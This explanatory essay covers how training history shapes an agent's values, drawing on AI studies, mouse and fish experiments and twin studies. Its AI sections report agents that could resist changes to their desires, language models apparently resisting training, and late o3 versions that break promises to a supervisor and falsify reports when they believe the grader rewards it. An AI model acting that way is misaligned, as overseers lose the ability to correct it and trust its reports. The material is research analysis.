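The programmer would be pleased in this case. But a robot that had picked up a desire for lamps could use the same foresight to avoid the docks that would remove that desire. Byrnes notes that others call something similar "exploration hacking". He finds the term's negative overtone misleading, because whether the behaviour is good for the programmer depends on which desires it protects.

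An AGI might also have more direct methods. Byrnes suggests that it could hack into itself and change its learning rates, build a successor with different code for updating desires, or give itself a way to inspect each update and undo it. People have little experience with this kind of control because brain surgery is much harder than editing a program.

An agent can protect only the desires it has when it becomes able to protect them, so the timing matters for path dependence. If two agents with the same reward function reach that point after different experiences, they may have different desires, and each may make its own permanent.

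### Why a capable agent might resist change

The argument that advanced agents will generally behave this way is an instance of instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will want some of the same means. Byrnes illustrates it with a man who desperately wants to prevent nuclear war and is making steady progress on a disarmament project that will take years. He turns down a drug or a meditation workshop that would leave him blissfully at peace with the world as it is, because the project would fail without his motivation.

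Written out, the argument has five premises:

1. The agent wants something about the distant future.
2. It can predict that a certain experience would change this desire.
3. It expects that the future it wants would then be less likely, because its own later efforts matter.
4. It judges that prospect by its present desires.
5. It is able to prevent the change, and no other desire of its own outweighs the wish to do so.

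An agent that meets all five premises will try to prevent the change. The agents in most experiments so far do not meet the second. A CoinRun agent that runs to the right does not know that a level with the coin elsewhere would alter what it pursues, so it cannot avoid such levels for that reason.

Byrnes defends the first premise by arguing that an AGI without desires about the future would be too ineffective to count as an AGI. The third premise limits what the agent has reason to protect. The disarmament campaigner could acquire a taste for oysters without threatening the commitment to disarmament, and Byrnes likewise expects an AGI to block only certain kinds of change. The fourth premise excludes agents that pursue reward itself, such as the second robot.

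Byrnes thinks people push the argument too far at the fifth premise. He considers it "a very strong default" but not inevitable, because an agent may have other desires that lead it to accept some changes or even seek them out. He points to people as proof that this is possible. Radical teenagers may tell their friends to shoot them if they ever become conservative, yet many adults are glad their desires have changed over the decades and think they have become wiser. An agent may also want to prevent a change and be unable to.

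The human example is weaker than it looks, as Byrnes partly concedes. Adults who approve of how their desires have changed are judging the change by their new desires, and they had little choice about ageing. Better evidence would come from people who wanted a change before it happened, such as someone who takes up classical music hoping to come to like it. Such cases are common enough to support his cautious conclusion, although few threaten a project the person cares deeply about.

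Researchers have observed some language models apparently trying to keep training from changing their preferences, but this does not show how often such efforts would succeed.

### Reactions that confirm themselves

A learned reaction can also persist without any wish to keep it, even after repeated exposure to the thing that should correct it. Byrnes calls this problem "trapped priors", a term from a 2021 essay by the writer Scott Alexander. He hypothesizes that an innate brain system produces bodily reactions such as physiological arousal, and that a learned predictor of those reactions can also trigger them. If the mere idea of a spider causes strong arousal, that arousal makes the prediction come true, and the brain gets no signal that a garden spider didn't warrant it.

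A simple model shows how much this can slow learning. Let p be the alarm that a person expects from a spider, and let the alarm they actually feel be

a = w × p + (1 − w) × g

where g is the alarm that the senses alone would justify, and w is the weight of the expectation. Garden spiders are harmless, so g = 0. After each encounter the expectation moves a tenth of the way towards a. If w = 0, the expectation falls by 10% each time and halves within seven encounters. If w = 0.95, it falls by 0.5% each time and takes 139 encounters to halve. If w = 1, it never changes.

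This differs from the hot stove effect, in which the learner lacks data. Here the person may see spiders every day, but the fear distorts the data. Byrnes says the reaction may persist through thousands of repetitions and that correcting it may take carefully designed exposure therapy. In the model, such therapy would have to reduce w, for instance by keeping the encounter so mild that the senses have more influence than the expectation.

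Trapped priors also make it harder to separate values from reward. Byrnes treats the bodily reaction as contributing to a person's reward, so two people with the same innate system but different early scares would get different rewards from the same spider. Someone who knew only the innate system could not predict the difference.

Byrnes suggests, as an oversimplified hypothesis, that a related mechanism preserves people's concern for those who are absent. On his account, people learn to recognise others' feelings when someone is physically present, and this learning pauses when nobody is there. The learned model still responds to thoughts of absent people, so most people don't gradually learn that it is fine to cheat a friend who isn't in the room, even though cheating would sometimes benefit them.

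In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes goes back and forth on how long such values could last without fresh contact, writing out both sides as a dialogue. The pessimist points out that when Byrnes is tempted to say something dishonest, he imagines being caught and feeling ashamed. An AGI far more powerful than the people around it might find being caught unthinkable, and then nothing would hold it back. The pessimist adds that people with unchecked power, or without social contact, do go off the rails. The optimist replies that people also take pride in their virtues, and may care how they would look to a cartoon character who could never catch them. Lee Kuan Yew held great power in Singapore for decades and, in the optimist's view, remained fairly sane and humble. Even if people need occasional correction from others, programmers might be able to change the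 setting that would give an AGI the same need.

### Training stages in language models

Nobody can yet observe these mechanisms in a brain-like AGI. Language models offer a different kind of evidence, because developers train them in stages and can check whether attitudes from an earlier stage survive a later one. A model first learns to predict text, then learns to imitate sample answers in supervised fine-tuning. Preference optimisation then makes it more likely to give answers that people or other models prefer.

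Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, followed four Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, through the last two stages of training. They collected 550 questions on 11 topics, such as whether a country should stop immigration. At regular points, each model answered every question five times, and GPT-4o rated whether each answer supported, opposed or was neutral about the topic. The researchers checked a sample of 100 ratings and agreed with 92% of them. They defined a model's value on a topic as its average probability of taking each stance.

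Fine-tuning changed these stances quickly. When the smallest Llama model trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, its probability of giving a neutral answer about immigration rose by 0.38, nearing its peak within the first 9% of training. When the same model trained on Alpaca, a set of artificial instructions and answers, that probability hardly changed, but the probability of an answer supporting immigration rose by 0.15. These shifts matched the data, as 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive. Both datasets were built mainly to teach models to follow instructions, and their effect on stances was unplanned.

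The earlier stances persisted through later preference optimisation with two popular datasets, but they were not fixed. Bhatia and colleagues report that this training changed little, though their own figures suggest a somewhat larger effect. On climate change, one method raised the probability of support by 0.27, another by 0.20 and the third by only 0.01. The first two increases were larger than the 0.15 that Alpaca had added on immigration.

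The researchers traced this persistence partly to the data. In the popular datasets, the preferred and rejected answers mostly took the same stance and differed in style or length, so they gave models little signal to change their stance. To test this explanation, the researchers built a dataset of 9,453 prompts, each with one supporting and one opposing answer. They trained some models to prefer the supporting answers and others to prefer the opposing ones.

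The three methods gave very different results with this data. In the smallest Llama model, direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from the pairs without a separate reward model, raised support for immigration by 0.53 when the preferred answers were supportive. When the preferred answers were opposed, DPO moved the model only part of the way towards opposition. SimPO, a related method, raised support by just 0.15. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning method that uses a reward model, changed support by 0.02 or less in either direction.

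PPO's result follows from its objective, which includes a penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned model. It maximises

average reward − β × (distance from the fine-tuned model)

where the distance measures how much the probabilities of the two models' answers differ, and β sets the strength of the penalty. For an ideal learner with this objective, the final odds of two answers are the starting odds multiplied by e^(d/β), where d is the difference between their rewards. Suppose a supportive answer earns 1 more than an opposed one.

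| Starting chance of support | Final chance with β = 1 | Final chance with β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 23% | Over 99.9% |
| 50% | 73% | Over 99.9% |

With the stronger penalty, the two models would remain different however long they trained. Bhatia and colleagues found the same pattern in practice, since PPO changed stances more when they reduced β, the weight on the penalty. The early stance therefore survives because the developers set up the later stage to preserve it, rather than because an agent is protecting its own desires.

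Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties* reports a similar persistence in much larger models. The researchers gave supervised fine-tuning, but none of the later training, to versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only learned to predict text. They compared these models with the finished products on moral dilemmas, harmful requests, a programming task that allowed cheating, and 50,000 prompts from real users. The fine-tuned models and the finished products behaved very similarly. This surprised the researchers, who do not claim the result holds for other companies' models or future versions of Gemini.

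One commenter offered a more mundane explanation, that Gemini's later safety training may have been weak. Another asked how much of the behaviour came from the fine-tuning and how much from the original training on text, which the comparison does not separate. Both points are fair. If an early value survives weak or irrelevant training, that is little evidence that it is durable.

Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), at OpenAI, used reinforcement learning to train models on realistic scenarios that targeted beneficial traits. The models improved on dozens of benchmarks of aligned behaviour, including some in areas the training didn't cover, and the gains persisted when testers put the models under pressure.

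None of these studies reverses the stages. To test whether order matters, researchers could fine-tune one copy of a model on WildChat and then Alpaca, and another on Alpaca and then WildChat. If both ended up with the stances of the dataset used last, the early stage would have had no lasting effect on stances.

### When later training changes what a model follows

Within a single training stage, early behaviour can be a poor guide to later behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) studied four saved versions of OpenAI's o3, from early to late in one reinforcement learning run that trained capabilities and included no safety training. The paper examined reward-seeking, the extent to which each version's behaviour depended on what it believed its grader (the automated process that scores its answers) would reward.

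A model that wants to help users and one that wants to please its grader usually behave alike, as do the dock-seeker and the lamp-seeker. To tell the two apart, the researchers gave the models false beliefs by training them further on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents. One copy of a model learned that the grader preferred single quotation marks in computer code while OpenAI's leadership preferred double ones. Another copy learned the reverse. If a model's code changed with the grader's supposed preference, the model was trying to please the grader.

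They had tried documents about only one party's preferences, but models tended to assume that the other parties would agree. Stating the preferences in a prompt also had a drawback, since a capable model might recognise a test. To compare behaviours with different starting rates, they measured

gap = logit(rate when the grader favours the behaviour) − logit(rate when the grader opposes it)

where logit(r) = ln[r/(1 − r)] and the other party always takes the opposite view. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

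They first tested the method on models they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. It usually identified the right party, except that the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks.

Across 14 sets of coding tasks, o3's average gap in favour of the grader grew during the run. The gap between two other parties, such as users and leadership, changed much less, which counts against the idea that later versions were simply better at absorbing the documents. The growth was clear on two of the four main sets and mixed on the other two.

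In a test of honesty, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish its task only by using it. The documents described either a grader that favored finished tasks and leadership that favored honesty, or the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader wanted finished tasks | Broke its promise when the grader wanted honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
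| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late version was more honest than the early one when it believed the grader wanted honesty, and much less honest when it believed the opposite. Testing it under only one of those beliefs would have given a misleading picture of how training had changed it. A second test, on falsifying reports, gave similar results. The early version broke its promise less often than usual with either set of documents, perhaps because both sets drew attention to honesty. The exact percentages are therefore less informative than the widening gap between the two conditions.

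The effect comes from a single training run and may not be general. In a course project, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the method with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Højmark and colleagues, however, cite an Anthropic report that unspoken reasoning about graders grew during the training of Claude Fable 5. They also found that models trained to exploit flaws in their tests became more sensitive to the grader. The average shift in one feature of the models' code rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

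Once a model has learned to seek reward, further training may not easily undo this. The usual remedy for a wrong goal is to add situations where pursuing it earns less reward than pursuing the right one, like the mazes with cheese away from the corner. But a reward-seeker that correctly predicts what its grader will reward earns full reward in the new situations too. Højmark and colleagues argue that training then has nothing to penalise, and may only teach the model more about what graders reward. Reward-seeking would then persist without the model doing anything to protect it.

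### How a trait spreads during training

Why would reinforcement learning favour this trait over ordinary skill at each task? *Physics of RL* explores the question with a toy model. Suppose a language model reasons about its reward in a share p of its attempts. These attempts succeed at a rate s₁ and the others at a rate s₀. In the simplest model of selection, p changes at a rate proportional to

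p(1 − p)(s₁ − s₀)

so the trait spreads as long as it brings more success. It spreads slowly when it is very rare, because few attempts show its advantage. In terms of the log-odds of the trait, ln[p/(1 − p)], the growth is simply proportional to s₁ − s₀.

*Physics of RL* adds that both kinds of attempt improve with practice and can eventually become perfect. The gap s₁ − s₀ then disappears, and selection stops. The share at that point depends on how far selection moved it before the gap closed. For example, suppose the log-odds rise each round by five times the gap, which starts at 0.4. If ordinary skill learning halves the gap every round, the log-odds rise by 4 in total. If the gap shrinks by only 20% a round, they rise by 10.

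| Starting share of reward-seeking | Final share if the gap halves each round | Final share if it shrinks by 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5% | 96% |
| 1% | 36% | Over 99% |
| 10% | 86% | Over 99.9% |

In every cell the model ends up with a perfect score whichever way it reasons, so the score would not reveal the difference and further training on the same tasks would not remove it. Earlier stages of training set the starting share, so they can affect how the model ends up reasoning even though they no longer affect its score. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes a similar "rich-get-richer" effect.

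Varied training can favor a general habit over a trick that helps with only one task. Asking what the grader wants, for example, may help with many tasks. Suppose this habit starts in one attempt in 10,000. Training on a single task that raises its log-odds by 4 would bring it to only about 0.5% of attempts. If 30 other tasks each raised the log-odds by another 0.4, the total rise would be 16 and the habit would appear in 99.9% of attempts. In the simulations in *Physics of RL*, a habit that started out rarer likewise needed a greater variety of tasks before it took over.

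The toy model's result depends on reasoning about reward helping on average and carrying over between tasks at least as well as ordinary skills do. The model also ignores the effort such reasoning takes. It assumes that ordinary skill does not improve attempts that involve such reasoning, which the post calls unrealistic. The tasks all run in parallel, but the post reports that some experiments with a curriculum of increasing difficulty led to much the same conclusions. If so, the variety of tasks and the starting habits would matter more than the order of the tasks.

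Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. The framework measures the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. The researchers checked it on several training set-ups and models. They hope to identify which pressures make harmful traits spread, so that developers can address the cause.

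### One reward function throughout

Language models differ from an agent that learns all its values from a single reward function. Their training stages have different objectives, so a stance that a model learns in fine-tuning and keeps into preference optimisation began as imitation of sample answers rather than as a response to reward. Some later stages explicitly penalise the model for changing. A language model also normally has no separate value function, so it is hard to tell a new desire from a new belief about what people want. Developers usually stop updating its weights before release, whereas Byrnes expects a brain-like AGI to keep learning.

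The o3 run comes closest, because its versions differ only in how long they had trained by reinforcement learning. But the run started from a model that had already learned from a vast amount of human text, including text about rewards and graders. An agent that started with random values would have to discover through experience what its reward function rewards, and it could not protect its values until it had learned a good deal about itself.

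## Animals and people who share a reward system

A language model learns from human text before anyone rewards it, whereas an animal starts life with an inherited reward system. Genetically identical animals inherit nearly the same one, so if two of them grow up to want different things, the difference should come from their experience or from chance events during development.

This reasoning assumes that the same genes build the same reward system and that the system then stays the same, but either assumption can fail. In *Pre-existing visual responses in a projection-defined dopamine population explain individual learning trajectories*, Pan-Vazquez, Sanchez Araujo and colleagues (2024) found that some neurons that release dopamine, a chemical that helps the brain learn from reward, already responded to visual signals before training. These responses helped explain why individuals learned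 a task differently. *Social interactions impact on the dopaminergic system and drive individuality* reports that social life can also alter the dopamine system later, in genetically identical mice living in groups. In both cases, animals with the same genes may in effect have different reward functions, so a difference in what they want would not strictly be path dependence.

### One task, several ways to solve it

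In *Dopamine encodes deep network teaching signals for individual learning trajectories*, Liebana, Laffere and colleagues (2025) trained 40 mice on a single task for weeks. A striped pattern appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse turned a wheel to bring it to the centre. A correct turn earned a drop of water. On some trials the screen stayed blank, and either choice earned water half the time. The rules stayed the same throughout. Thirty mice reached 70% accuracy, typically after 19 days.

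At first the mice ignored the pattern, and many favoured one side. Later, some learned to respond to both the left-hand and right-hand patterns. Others used only one, choosing right when the pattern was on the right and left otherwise. These mice became about as accurate as the rest, because a pattern that was not on the right had to be on the left. The difference showed on blank screens, which a mouse using only the right-hand pattern treated like a pattern on the left.

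The early preference predicted the later strategy, as mice tended to learn about the pattern on the side they had favoured. Liebana and colleagues attribute the early preferences partly to luck in the first rewards and partly to innate tendencies such as handedness. They did not manipulate these preferences, so the experiment does not establish how much luck alone can influence the later strategy. A stronger test would give randomly chosen mice extra water on one side in the first few days.

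What a mouse had already learned also affected what it learned next from the same dopamine signal. In five mice with one-sided strategies, the researchers triggered dopamine release after wrong choices. This made the mice less accurate when the pattern they relied on appeared, but not when the pattern they ignored appeared. Extra water after wrong choices had a broader effect, which extended to blank screens.

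To explain the different routes, Liebana and colleagues built a small neural network that estimates the value of choosing left and of choosing right. It has one input for each pattern and a constant input for everything that stays the same between trials. Each input acts through two weights in a row, and its strength is their product. This makes early differences in strength grow. Suppose two inputs have strengths of 0.01 and 0.02, each from a pair of equal weights, and every update raises each weight by a tenth of its partner. After 20 updates the strengths are 0.45 and 0.91. In a network with one layer, where an update adds the same amount to both strengths, the difference would still be 0.01.

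A run that happens to favour the right then goes through these steps:

1. The constant input gains value for choosing right, so the network mostly chooses right.
2. It discovers that choosing right pays when the right-hand pattern is present.
3. The constant input loses some of its credit for right choices. The network starts to choose left when the right-hand pattern is absent, and this pays too.
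4. It now chooses well without the left-hand pattern, and learns about that pattern only slowly.

In the model, each stage lies near a saddle point, a set of weights where the average update is zero but a small push in some directions grows. Learning slows there but does not stop permanently. An early preference determines the route and can cause long delays, but it does not determine the final result, because all the routes lead towards the same best solution. Some simulated learners stayed near an early saddle point for the whole run, which may explain the mice that never learned the task.

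Whether the network developed one-sided strategies also depended on its design. A one-layer version did not develop them, and neither did a version that had more connections between the visual inputs and the next layer and allowed negative weights. The same early luck can therefore affect some learners much more than others.

All these mice were working for water, so the experiment shows different strategies rather than different values.

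### Identical genes in one enclosure

In an experiment published in 2013, Freund and colleagues put forty genetically identical mice in a complex enclosure for months. *Social Determinants of Inter-Individual Variability and Vulnerability* describes how the mice came to differ greatly in how much they explored and how widely they ranged. Those that roamed more also grew more neurons in the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory. According to *What Is Adult Hippocampal Neurogenesis Good for?*, differences in roaming accounted for 20% of the variation in the number of new neurons.

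A follow-up, *Selective increases in inter-individual variability in response to environmental enrichment*, proposes that behaviour changes the brain, which changes behaviour in turn, so that small initial differences grow. The mice would then resemble Page's Polya urn. But each mouse was also part of the others' surroundings. If one kept to a corner, a stronger mouse may have driven it there, and the two would then have had very different environments in the same enclosure.

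*Individual behavioral trajectories shape whole-brain connectivity in mice* describes a later group of 38 female mice tracked for 12 weeks. Some kept roaming widely, while others came to roam less. The researchers compared 15 of each and left out the other eight to sharpen the contrast, so the two groups are the ends of a range and may not be distinct types.

These enclosure studies mainly measure activity. A mouse that covers more ground may find new places more rewarding, or it may be less fearful or more energetic. To detect a difference in values, researchers would have to give the mice a choice, such as between food and an unexplored room.

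### Fish that differ from birth

The Amazon molly is an all-female fish whose offspring are clones of their mother. In *Behavioural individuality in clonal fish arises despite near-identical rearing conditions*, Bierbach, Laskowski and Wolf (2017) raised newborn mollies alone in highly standardised tanks. They found substantial and repeatable differences in behaviour, though they had expected the fish to behave much alike. Raising fish with more social contact did not make their behaviour more varied.

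Later work suggests that experience is not the main source of individual differences in behaviour. *Reproductive individuality of clonal fish raised in near-identical environments* cites differences in activity on the first day of life, and *The emergence and development of behavioral individuality in clonal fish* suggests that individuality begins with processes before birth, although behaviour keeps changing afterwards. *Born This Way* reports that this individuality also persists under ecological stress.

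The fish are therefore more like neural networks with different random starting weights than like networks that saw their data in a different order. The fish differ from one another in activity, which is weak evidence about values. They also make the mouse results harder to interpret, because genetically identical mice may have differed before they entered the enclosure.

### The dispute about human upbringing

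Shard theory, which the AI researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner set out in 2022, treats a person's values as many separate influences on decisions, called shards. Each shard forms through past rewards and becomes active in similar situations. A baby that enjoys juice, for example, acquires a shard that makes it reach for juice. Shard theorists hold that value formation is strongly path-dependent, partly because an early desire can steer a person away from experiences that would strengthen competing desires, as Byrnes's wish to avoid addiction keeps him away from cocaine.

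Twin and adoption studies seem to count against this. If childhood experience fixed adult values, children from the same home should grow up more alike than their genes explain. The simplest twin method compares r₁, the correlation between identical twins on some trait, with r₂, the correlation between fraternal twins, who share about half of the genes that vary between people. It divides the variation into three parts:

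genes = 2(r₁ − r₂)  
shared environment = 2r₂ − r₁  
unshared environment = 1 − r₁

If r₁ is 0.50 and r₂ is 0.25, genes and the unshared environment each account for half the variation, and the shared environment accounts for none. The method assumes, among other things, that genetic effects simply add up and that identical twins do not have more similar surroundings merely because they are identical. Adoption studies avoid some of these assumptions by testing whether unrelated children raised in the same home resemble each other.

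Results for personality are close to this example. *Heritability of personality* (Vukasović and Bratko, 2015), a meta-analysis covering more than 100,000 people, attributed 40% of the differences to genes. The figure was 47% in twin studies and 22% in family and adoption studies, possibly because some genes have effects only in combination. *Personality Genomics* (Schwaba, Nivard and colleagues, 2025) puts the genetic share at 30–60% and the unshared environment at 40–70%, and reports that effects of the shared environment are typically absent. The shared environment accounts for more of the differences in human traits in general. *Missing compared to what?* cites a 2015 analysis by Polderman and others of almost 18,000 traits and 14.6 million twin pairs, which attributed 49% of the differences to genes and 17% to the shared environment.

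Byrnes relies on this evidence in *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL*. He believes that people learn their desires by reinforcement learning and that parents have little effect on adult personality. To reconcile the two, he contrasts a "learn-then-get-stuck" story, in which children keep the habits they acquire, with a "continuous learning" story, in which adults go on adapting to whatever suits their innate reward function. He considers the second generally right, because adults who move, change jobs and fall in love try out many ways of living and find those that appeal to them. Societies have also changed their minds, as Americans did about gay marriage. He allows for exceptions, such as childhood phobias and regional accents. Since people inherit different reward functions, he expects adult personalities to be heritable.

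He says parents also have so little influence because they never controlled the child's rewards. A child may enjoy a defiant thought thousands of times a day, whereas praise comes only a few times a day, is often misdirected and may be unwelcome. This is plausible, but it weakens the evidence for continuous learning, because if parents hardly affected what the child found rewarding, there may have been little early learning for later experience to correct.

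Effects that appear in childhood and then fade are better evidence. In *The heritability of human values*, the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller cites a review in which the heritability of intelligence rises from about 20% in infancy to about 80% in adulthood, while the influence of the shared home typically declines. However, intelligence is an ability rather than a value, and Miller describes a pattern for personality that changes much less with age.

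Miller uses these findings to criticise shard theory as a near-"blank slate" view of human nature. One of the theory's proponents replied that he guessed genes explain about half the variation in a typical trait, including values, and that the theory concerns how genes affect values, not how much. Byrnes was also not surprised by rising heritability. He suggests that someone whose reward function disposes them towards authoritarian ideas cannot adopt those ideas until they have heard them. On this point, the two sides disagree less about the data than about whether later experience is usually varied enough to undo the effects of early experience.

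### What the twin figures leave open

Bratko, Butković and Vukasović Hlupić (2017) emphasise in *Heritability of Personality* that heritability describes a population. It depends on how much environments differ within that population. Suppose genes contribute 50 units of variance to a trait, homes contribute 2 and everything else contributes 48. Homes explain 2% of the variation. If homes differed ten times as much, their variance would be a hundred times larger, or 200 units. Homes would then explain 67% of the variation, and heritability would fall from 50% to 17%, even though people would learn exactly as before.

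Most twin and adoption studies compare fairly ordinary homes within one country. In *Heritability*, Byrnes warns that their results do not cover extreme neglect, severe poverty, new technologies or unusually skilled parenting. For example, children adopted from very poor countries by families in rich ones grow up with higher IQs.

The large unshared part matters even more for path dependence. If two identical twins diverge because one happened to win an early race, the divergence counts as unshared environment. So would a difference between two cleaning robots from the same building that arose because they turned different ways on their first morning. A shared-environment estimate of zero is compatible with strong path dependence if chance events, rather than parents, set the path. When identical twins correlate at 0.50, the typical gap between them is 71% as large as the gap between two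 strangers.

Experience explains only part of that gap. *Genetics of biologically based psychological differences* explains that the unshared part also includes new mutations, random biological processes and measurement error. If a fifth of the variation were measurement error, the 71% would fall to 61%. Luck can also lead to different outcomes for people who want the same things. In *Non-Shared Environment Doesn’t Just Mean Schools And Peers* (2016), Scott Alexander imagines identical twins who both sell cocaine, but only one sells to an undercover officer. Their criminal records would differ even though they might have the same values.

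Researchers have had little success finding the experiences responsible. Byrnes cites a review by Turkheimer and Waldron in which differences in how parents, friends and teachers treated siblings had no effect distinguishable from zero. The cause could be a long series of small accidents, which would fit shard theory, or biological noise like that in the clonal fish, and twin studies alone cannot distinguish between them.

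The variation attributed to genes can include effects of experience too. Schwaba and colleagues point out that if people with a genetic taste for thrills seek out riskier surroundings, standard twin models count the consequences as genetic. Identical twins may resemble each other partly because similar tastes led them into similar experiences.

Finally, personality traits are not goals, and Schwaba and colleagues list the two as separate components of personality. Two equally conscientious people can devote themselves to opposite causes. Miller replies that traits reflect values; extraverts, for example, value company more. Some studies also measure narrower attitudes. In *The winding roads to adulthood*, a study of young adult twins, concern for the environment was 53% heritable. *Nuanced HEXACO*, which examined single questionnaire items in four countries, found a median shared-environment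 effect of zero in each, though estimates for some items were as high as 31%.

The shared environment has a much larger effect on some specific commitments. Byrnes cites studies in which it strongly influenced religious affiliation and political party, but not whether people were liberal or conservative overall. He also notes that someone who grows up in Churubusco, a tiny town in Indiana, is far more likely than other Americans to live there as an adult, because they know the town exists and what life there is like.

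Byrnes compares this to incomplete exploration in reinforcement learning. By adulthood, he argues, everyone has tried being dishonest or vain often enough to learn whether it suits them, but they may never discover an obscure hobby they would have loved. This explains Churubusco better than religion, since most adults know that other religions exist. Byrnes describes religion and political party as defaults that people pick up in childhood and often never change.

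## Predicting an agent's values from its reward code

A complete description of a child's innate drives would not reveal which religion or political party the child will adopt, since that depends heavily on the home. Something similar may hold for AI systems, which would disappoint anyone who hopes to learn what an agent will want by reading its reward function. The argument has four premises:

1. Reward code does not determine what the agent experiences.
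2. After a finite amount of training, the agent's values depend on the learning algorithm, the starting weights and the sequence of experience, as well as on the code.
3. Further training does not always remove the differences that result.
4. The differences that remain can matter in situations that training did not cover.

If all four are true, nobody can reliably predict an agent's values from its reward code alone. The code could still be the most important influence, and someone who also knew other facts about the training might predict the values well.

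### What the code leaves out

Reward code scores outcomes, but those outcomes depend on the environment and the agent's own actions. In *From Optimal Policies to Individual Differences*, Govoni, Bartashevich and colleagues (2026) point out that initially identical agents can develop different behaviour just by interacting with their surroundings. They also complain that researchers usually publish only the average or the best of their runs, which hides how much the runs differed.

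Programmers could also try to control the agent's experience by designing its training environment. Replying to a comment on *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes agrees that they need to design the environment and the reward function together, although they can hardly control the real world, where he expects an AGI to keep learning. He also thinks that no environment could make up for a bad reward function. That is a reason to work hard on the reward code, but the code alone is still not enough to predict the agent's values.

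Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, trained a small language model, Qwen3.5-2B, by reinforcement learning 60 times. The runs had nearly the same setup, including the same starting weights and the same 2,400 prompts in the same order. Most prompts were questions about the model itself. The trained models had quite different personalities. Some claimed to have feelings, one expressed love for the universe, and another sounded like a party loyalist. Before this training, the model always identified itself as Qwen, but trained versions gave identities ranging from Llama-3 to the Guardian Angel of China.

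The set-up makes this result less general than it looks. After each answer, the program prompted the model to rate its own answer from 0 to 9, without giving any criteria, and used the rating as the reward. The ratings changed as the model changed, so runs with the same reward code probably had different rewards. A fixed scoring rule might have kept the runs closer together. Zhong describes the work as a toy project, but it is still a warning about any reward function that relies on a model's judgement, because the same code could reward different things in different runs.

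When predicting an agent's values, a developer can use the algorithm, the starting weights and the planned tasks as well as the reward code. In a simulation with a fixed random seed, these together completely determine the result of training. But the only general way to work out that result is to run the training, and by then the developer can examine the agent and no longer needs a prediction.

A shortcut would be more useful, and Brown and Young found one for their mazes. Their model of how features gain value uses the same 57 fitted numbers for all 298 agents in the full experiment, although each agent's network has 4.8 million weights. After they fitted it to agents trained on one object, it also predicted the preferences of agents trained on two in sequence. This is good evidence that a known training history can make values largely predictable. However, they tested one kind of network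 and one algorithm, in mazes whose objects differed only in colour and shape. They also chose what each agent would learn to reach, whereas nobody could write down the training history in advance for an agent that decides for itself where to go next.

### What more training can remove

The most serious objection is that differences between agents are temporary, because learning keeps pushing their values towards the reward function. Byrnes gives the example of a mouse that learns to like a smell because it comes before cheese. If the smell stops being followed by cheese, the mouse soon loses interest in it. What the mouse likes therefore depends mainly on its reward function and where it lives now, whatever happened when it was young.

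Geodesic's toy models support this for a simple learner that chooses among a few actions. If the learner follows the exact average update and trains long enough, it always ends up taking an action with the highest reward. But when two actions share the highest reward, the same update makes an early difference between them grow.

Suppose every dock in the robot's training has a green lamp above it. On each attempt the robot either heads for docks, heads for lamps or fails. The first two always earn 1 and failure earns 0. Training changes the robot's score for each option by an amount proportional to

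(chance of choosing the option) × (its reward − average reward)

and the options with higher scores become more likely. The second factor is the same for docks and lamps, so whichever the robot already chooses more often gets the larger increase. Geodesic proves that the ratio between two such options never stops growing. If the robot initially heads for docks in 6% of attempts and for lamps in 4%, its progress looks like this:

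| Attempts that succeed | Successes that come from heading for docks |
|---|---|
| 10% | 60% |
| 50% | 69% |
| 99% | 92% |
| 99.9% | 97% |

A robot that started with the two percentages swapped would become a lamp-seeker, and its success rate would be exactly the same throughout. Even robots that start with equal percentages can come to seek different things, because real training estimates each update from a limited number of attempts, so a few early successes of one kind can push a robot toward that kind. Geodesic stresses that none of this proves that large language models behave the same way.

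A learner that adds up the values of features can keep an early difference in another way. Suppose one robot starts with a value of 0.4 for docks and 0 for lamps, and another starts with the reverse. Each sees a dock with a lamp, expects a reward of 0.4 and receives 1. Training corrects the 0.6 error by adding 0.3 to the value of each feature. The first robot now values docks at 0.7 and lamps at 0.3, and the second has the reverse. Both now predict the reward for a dock with a lamp perfectly, so seeing more of them would change nothing. Only a dock or a lamp on its own would produce an error for training to correct.

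More training reliably removes only those differences in values that affect reward in the situations the agent meets, and even that may take too long. A commenter on Byrnes's *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL* argues that people rarely get stuck for good, but there are so many possible ways of living that reaching a better one may take more than a lifetime.

Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) report that most reinforcement learning systems in real-world use stop learning once deployed, and that developers retrain them when performance declines. They argue that deployed agents should never stop adapting. In systems that do stop, any difference left at the end of training will stay at least until retraining.

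### Agents that plan with the reward code

An agent might not need learned values. It could use its world model to simulate each plan, run the reward code on the simulated events, and choose the plan with the highest total reward. Its early experience could then give it false beliefs but not wrong values.

This works for short tasks, but in longer ones the agent cannot simulate far enough. If it receives a steady reward and has a discount factor of 0.99, about 61% of its return lies more than 50 steps ahead. But even with only two choices at each step, there are about 10¹⁵ different 50-step plans. Agents therefore usually stop a simulation early and use a learned value function to estimate the remaining return.

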